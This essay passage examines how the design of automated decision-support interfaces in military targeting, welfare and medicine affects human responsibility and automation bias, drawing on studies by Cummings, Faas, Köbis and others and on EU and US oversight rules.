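If such an exercise showed that officers objected less often with the software, an army could keep the software but change what officers see on the screen and what they must do before approving a target. Mary Cummings, the former F-18 pilot, worked on this problem as an engineer. She introduced the idea of the moral buffer in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) and extended the argument to hospitals in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006).

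### Cummings's moral buffer

Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for an object or process, such as an interface or an automated recommendation, that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. She distinguishes it from moral disengagement, which happens in a person's mind. A buffer can contribute to disengagement, and engineers can redesign a buffer much more easily than they can change a person's conscience.

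An interface can distance operators from the harm they cause by making the victims seem remote or by making the computer seem to make the decisions. Airline pilots ask "Why did it do that?" about their flight software, and they are more likely to see it as having a will of its own when it acts without them and gives them little feedback. In one study that Cummings cites, the 29 computer science students interviewed tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors.

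Most of Cummings's examples are military. Planners of older cruise missiles needed months and could not redirect a missile after launch. Newer missiles could fly more than 1,000 miles and take a new target in mid-flight within minutes, and Cummings feared that commanders would deliberate less carefully. She also criticised a mission-planning program for using a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. She conceded that someone could defend the dog as a way to calm a stressed planner, but thought that making the task seem fun was the wrong way to do it.

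Her main hospital example is APACHE, a score that helps doctors judge when further treatment is futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation. But if the score is usually right, overworked staff may start following it by default and tell themselves that the computer decided to turn off the life support.

An interface can also mislead operators who take their responsibility seriously, and feeling more guilt would do little to prevent their mistakes. When the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its display did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing. The crew had to work this out by comparing readings, and thought the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The crews had ten seconds to veto the computer's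 solution.

There was little evidence for the buffer in 2006. Cummings relied on David Grossman's claim that almost nobody refuses to fire from a distance, but some drone operators have refused. She also wrote that 70% of Milgram's volunteers refused to give the shocks when they could see the victim, but that figure was for volunteers who had to hold his hand on the shock plate. Nobody seems to have tested whether the dog made planners more careless.

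Cummings advises designers to leave more of the work to people when conditions change unpredictably, even if this is less efficient, because it keeps them engaged. She warns against features that resemble a video game, especially where decisions must be quick. She also suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, since people tend to put in less effort in groups.

An army could follow this last piece of advice and still have the benefit of a large staff, in which somebody is more likely to report an abuse. One officer would be responsible for each decision, but many others would see it. The two-button execution machine instead divided the responsibility and left almost nobody else in a position to object.

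### Roger Fisher's proposal for the nuclear codes

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, wanted the American president to have no moral buffer at all. He had served in the crew of a bomber in the Second World War, and worried about what he called "the problem of distancing", according to Task & Purpose. He imagined a president at a staff meeting ordering a nuclear attack with the words "On SIOP Plan One, the decision is affirmative". (SIOP was the American plan for nuclear war.)

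In March 1981 Fisher proposed putting the launch code in a capsule implanted next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would accompany the president everywhere, carrying a butcher's knife, and the president would personally have to kill the volunteer to get the code. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Heart of Deterrence*, quotes Fisher as saying that friends in the Pentagon called the idea terrible because having to kill someone would "distort the President's judgment". They added, "He might never push the button."

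This answer contains a serious objection. Nuclear deterrence works only if an enemy believes that the president would retaliate. If the president might be unable to use the knife, an enemy could be more tempted to strike first. Fisher could reply that a president who cannot kill one innocent person should not be able to kill millions, but deterrence consists of the threat to kill millions.

Another weakness of the proposal is that the president would have to use the knife in the same way whether the attack was going to kill a thousand soldiers or a hundred million civilians, so the experience could not help him tell a better order from a worse one. It would also stop a squeamish president more reliably than a cruel one. Himmler responded to watching a mass shooting at Minsk by ordering a search for another method of killing.

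Wellerstein also describes a mid-1980s proposal by the physicist Owen Chamberlain that the 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower each send a relative to live in the other. Chamberlain admitted that this was a gimmick. Its advantage over Fisher's proposal is that the attack itself would endanger the relatives, and a larger attack would endanger more of them. A good interface should likewise change what the operator sees according to the harm he is about to do.

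### Two interpretations of the same target

Facts about the target vary in this way, and an operator can get them without an ordeal. For military systems, de Greef and Leveringhaus (2015), in *Design for responsibility*, propose a partnership between operator and machine. It is meant to protect what they call moral perception, or knowledge of the facts that matter morally in a situation, such as whether an aircraft is carrying civilians. It works roughly like this:

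1. The operator and the machine's designers settle in advance who does what, in a "working agreement". On a warship, the machine might identify the radar contacts that are easy to classify, while an officer keeps the ambiguous ones.
2. The officer and the machine each interpret the situation separately. The machine does this even for the contacts that the officer has kept.
3. The system compares the two interpretations, along with the reasons for each.
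4. The officer looks at any disagreement and decides.

If an officer thinks an approaching aircraft is hostile, a machine can flag that it is climbing along a civilian route, which gives the officer a specific fact to check. Such a flag might have helped the crew of the USS Vincennes.

Eight navy officers tried the working agreements in a study. They liked the division of work, especially when they had to decide under pressure, and were relieved to concentrate on the harder tasks. Some disagreed with the machine but said they understood and respected its interpretation. The opinions of eight officers are encouraging, but they cannot show that the officers noticed more civilians or made fewer mistakes.

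Forming a judgment first may not protect the officer from automation bias either. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment, people who had already judged a picture but could not look at it again often deferred to the robot. The officer therefore needs to be able to open the evidence behind a disagreement, and needs time to examine it. The partnership would also fail if both partners used the same bad data. At Minab, an officer and a machine working from the old database could both have concluded that the school was part of a military base, and each would have seemed to confirm the other.

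### Overseers with only one option

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler part of an interface, the number of options it offers. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Six possible actions then appeared, and the person had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, which left some people with all six and others with four, two or one.

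In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. People with one option made better and faster decisions than the rest. Those with two or four options did no better than those with six, so reducing the options helped only when one remained. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, and afterwards the researchers asked who was responsible. People with one option felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two, four and six options did not differ significantly, and no group held the developer more responsible than another did.

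Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But nobody had a meaningful choice in the tenth flight, because nothing could have saved the drone. The people with one option were right to feel less responsible. Those with several options felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented, apparently because they seemed to have a choice.

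This makes the result more worrying, because an institution could add a few useless buttons and make staff feel responsible for decisions they do not control. The staff would then be in a moral crumple zone where they blame themselves. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and give an example from their own experiment, the option to reject all the actions. People chose it in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because it could not resolve the emergency.

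The participants were not experts and no real drone crashed, so the size of the effect could be quite different among soldiers or doctors. The experiment also measured how responsible participants felt. It did not test restraint, because none of them had to decide whether to harm someone.

### Blurring a partner's face

A face-blurring study by Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured what people were willing to do to someone else. They ran three experiments with about 200 people each. In the main task, each participant had $2 to divide with a partner and saw either a clear picture of the partner's face or one reduced to a grid of coloured squares. In the third experiment, the pair talked on a 30-second video call, and a filter blurred some partners' faces as they moved.

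Participants gave blurred partners about 14 cents less in the first experiment, 29 in the second and 17 in the third. Köbis and colleagues estimate that blurring made people about 15% more selfish across the three experiments. The effect appeared in the third experiment even though participants had just spoken to their partners and knew that they were real people.

Blurring might also be useful when a decision-maker ought to be impartial, as in an orchestra audition behind a screen. To test this, the researchers had participants divide $2 between the partner and the World Food Programme. Blurring made no difference to the charity's share in the first experiment, increased it in the second and reduced it in the third. The researchers had no convincing explanation for the inconsistent results.

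The selfishness result is solid for small sums of money. Köbis and colleagues attribute it to moral disengagement, but they recorded only how people divided the money, not whether blurring reduced guilt. Participants did not choose the filter, so the study does not show whether people who want to behave selfishly would switch it on.

### Five measures for a targeting or welfare screen

These studies and the earlier cases suggest five changes to an interface, although some have much better support than others.

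1. **Show who is affected.** *Tested, but only with small sums of money.* A targeting officer would see who else lives in the building, when someone last confirmed this, and an estimate of how many of them the strike would kill. A welfare officer would see the person's payslips and previous letters beside the alleged debt. Faces are not always appropriate. A triage committee has to choose between patients, and a photograph could make it favour the one who looks more like its members. The screen should show whatever bears on the decision, including facts that make the harm harder to justify.

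2. **Offer real alternatives, including refusal.** *Partly tested.* Faas and colleagues found that having several options affects how responsible people feel, but nobody has established that it leads to more justified refusals. An option is real if choosing it changes what happens. An officer might be able to ask for a newer image, postpone the strike, send the case to another analyst or reject the target. Rejecting it should stop the strike, and the system should not simply pass the same target to a colleague.

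3. **Require a reason.** *Tested in flight simulations.* Cummings describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000), in which some people had to justify their strategies and results. They showed less automation bias and did better overall. They had to account for themselves to somebody, so the result may not carry over to a text box that nobody reads. The rule should cover approvals as well as rejections, or tired staff will approve cases to avoid typing. It should also cover the people who set targets and cut-off scores, since participants in the die-roll experiments cheated most when they could give a machine a goal without saying how to reach it.

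4. **Return the outcome to the person who approved it.** *Untested as a way to preserve restraint.* The officer would learn who died and whether the identification was right, and not only that the bomb had destroyed the building. This would let him notice his mistakes. His emotional reaction is harder to predict, since Bolster and the commander of the same aircraft reacted in opposite ways to the same drone footage.

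5. **Do not present the AI as a moral agent.** *Partly tested, with a small effect.* The screen could list the evidence and its date, without a name, a voice or the words "I recommend". Faas and colleagues worry that people who treat an AI as a moral agent may assume that it has already taken moral considerations into account. But in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, a plain machine was almost as persuasive as one that talked like a person. A plainer screen is cheap and sensible, but it will not get rid of automation bias.

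Researchers have not tested the five designs together, and some could interfere with each other. An officer who has to give a reason, for example, may look only for evidence that supports it. Exercises with planted mistakes could test each design separately.

### How long a real review takes

All of these measures take time. If a system makes 300 recommendations a day, one person can approve them all in 100 minutes at 20 seconds each, the pace that one of Abraham's sources described. The same work would take 25 hours at five minutes each.

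If an officer can concentrate on reviews for five hours of a shift, the office needs five officers instead of one. If two people must check each case independently, it needs ten. The office could instead keep one officer and limit the system to 60 recommendations a day. If it neither adds officers nor limits recommendations, the officer has to go back to about a minute for each case, whatever the interface looks like.

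The extra time can still be worthwhile. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30 of the 300 recommendations are wrong, and that officers catch 3 of them in the quick review and 18 in the slow one. The slow review then prevents 15 more mistakes and takes 23 hours and 20 minutes longer, or about 93 minutes for each additional mistake prevented. Few people would think that too long to spend to avoid bombing the wrong family or billing someone for a debt she does not owe.

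Letting the software choose which cases get a five-minute review could save time, and it could work if most of the software's errors are in cases it marks as doubtful. But its confident mistakes, which might have included the school at Minab, would get the least attention. A random sample of the supposedly easy cases would also need the full five minutes.

### Distress, numbness, delay and staged concern

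An interface that keeps operators aware of harm will make some of them suffer more. Drone crews already see whom they kill, and their distress is part of the reason people look for ways to buffer operators from the harm. Institutions that adopt such interfaces therefore also need the debriefings, breaks and counselling that Blair and House recommend.

Content moderators, who watch disturbing material for hours so that others don't have to, deserve protection from the distress it causes. Köbis and colleagues note that moderators can already use software that blurs such material. Moderators did not cause the violence in a video and can't prevent it by feeling worse, so blurring removes distress without removing a restraint on harm, provided that they can still recognise what the video shows. An officer approving a strike is in a different position because he can still decide not to kill the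 people on his screen.

Showing operators more suffering can also numb them. Neuroscience News' *How the Internet Warps Human Morality* attributes compassion fatigue to constant information about suffering, which overtaxes people's empathy. That research concerns the internet, but an officer who looks at 60 families a day could easily become numb to them, as the policemen of Battalion 101 got used to something far worse, shooting civilians. Giving each officer fewer cases would probably help more than showing larger photographs.

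Delay can also kill people. De Greef and Leveringhaus give the example of a warship that detects an incoming missile at 30 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, the missile will hit in 100 seconds, and the crew must try several defences in that time. They should not have to write a paragraph before firing at it. But a planned strike on a house is rarely so urgent, and an army should not use the missile example to justify reviewing such a target in 20 seconds.

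Finally, an institution can use these interfaces to feign concern. Its officers may paste the same reason into every form and scroll past the photographs, much as slaughterhouse staff faked Grandin's audit, and the completed forms will then look like evidence of careful thought. Operators may also take their own discomfort as proof that they are decent people, and continue the work. Himmler encouraged his officers to think this way. If staff reject nothing in a year, even when somebody plants obvious mistakes, the interface is not affecting their decisions.

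### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in regulating the interface itself. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and interpret its output correctly;
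- remain aware of automation bias;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

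These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. A weaker duty already requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

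Article 14 comes closest to the second of the five measures, because it protects the power to refuse. It does not mention showing who is affected, giving reasons for an approval or telling the overseer the outcome, and it sets no minimum time for a review. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the article's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. A warning about automation bias is unlikely to help someone who has 100 minutes to review 300 cases.

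The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so Article 14 would not cover a European version of Lavender. Article 14 does cover AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits, but it might not apply to a scheme like Robodebt, because dividing a year's income by 26 may be too simple to count as AI.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, from 2012, is the basis of American policy on autonomous weapons. Its last confirmed update was in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense summarises its central rule as requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive governs weapons, so it probably does not apply directly to a planning system like Maven, which proposes targets to people.

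On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In a letter to the defence secretary that June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep a person involved. The Pentagon could therefore remove the operator from these weapons by changing doctrine and policy alone.

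The phrase "appropriate levels" of judgment has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The rules the panel approved would make it more specific by requiring weapons to allow human supervision, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and include ways to intervene, end an attack or take manual control. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. An inquiry could use those records to find out why a system had proposed a target, but would need a separate log to determine how long an officer had looked at the target.
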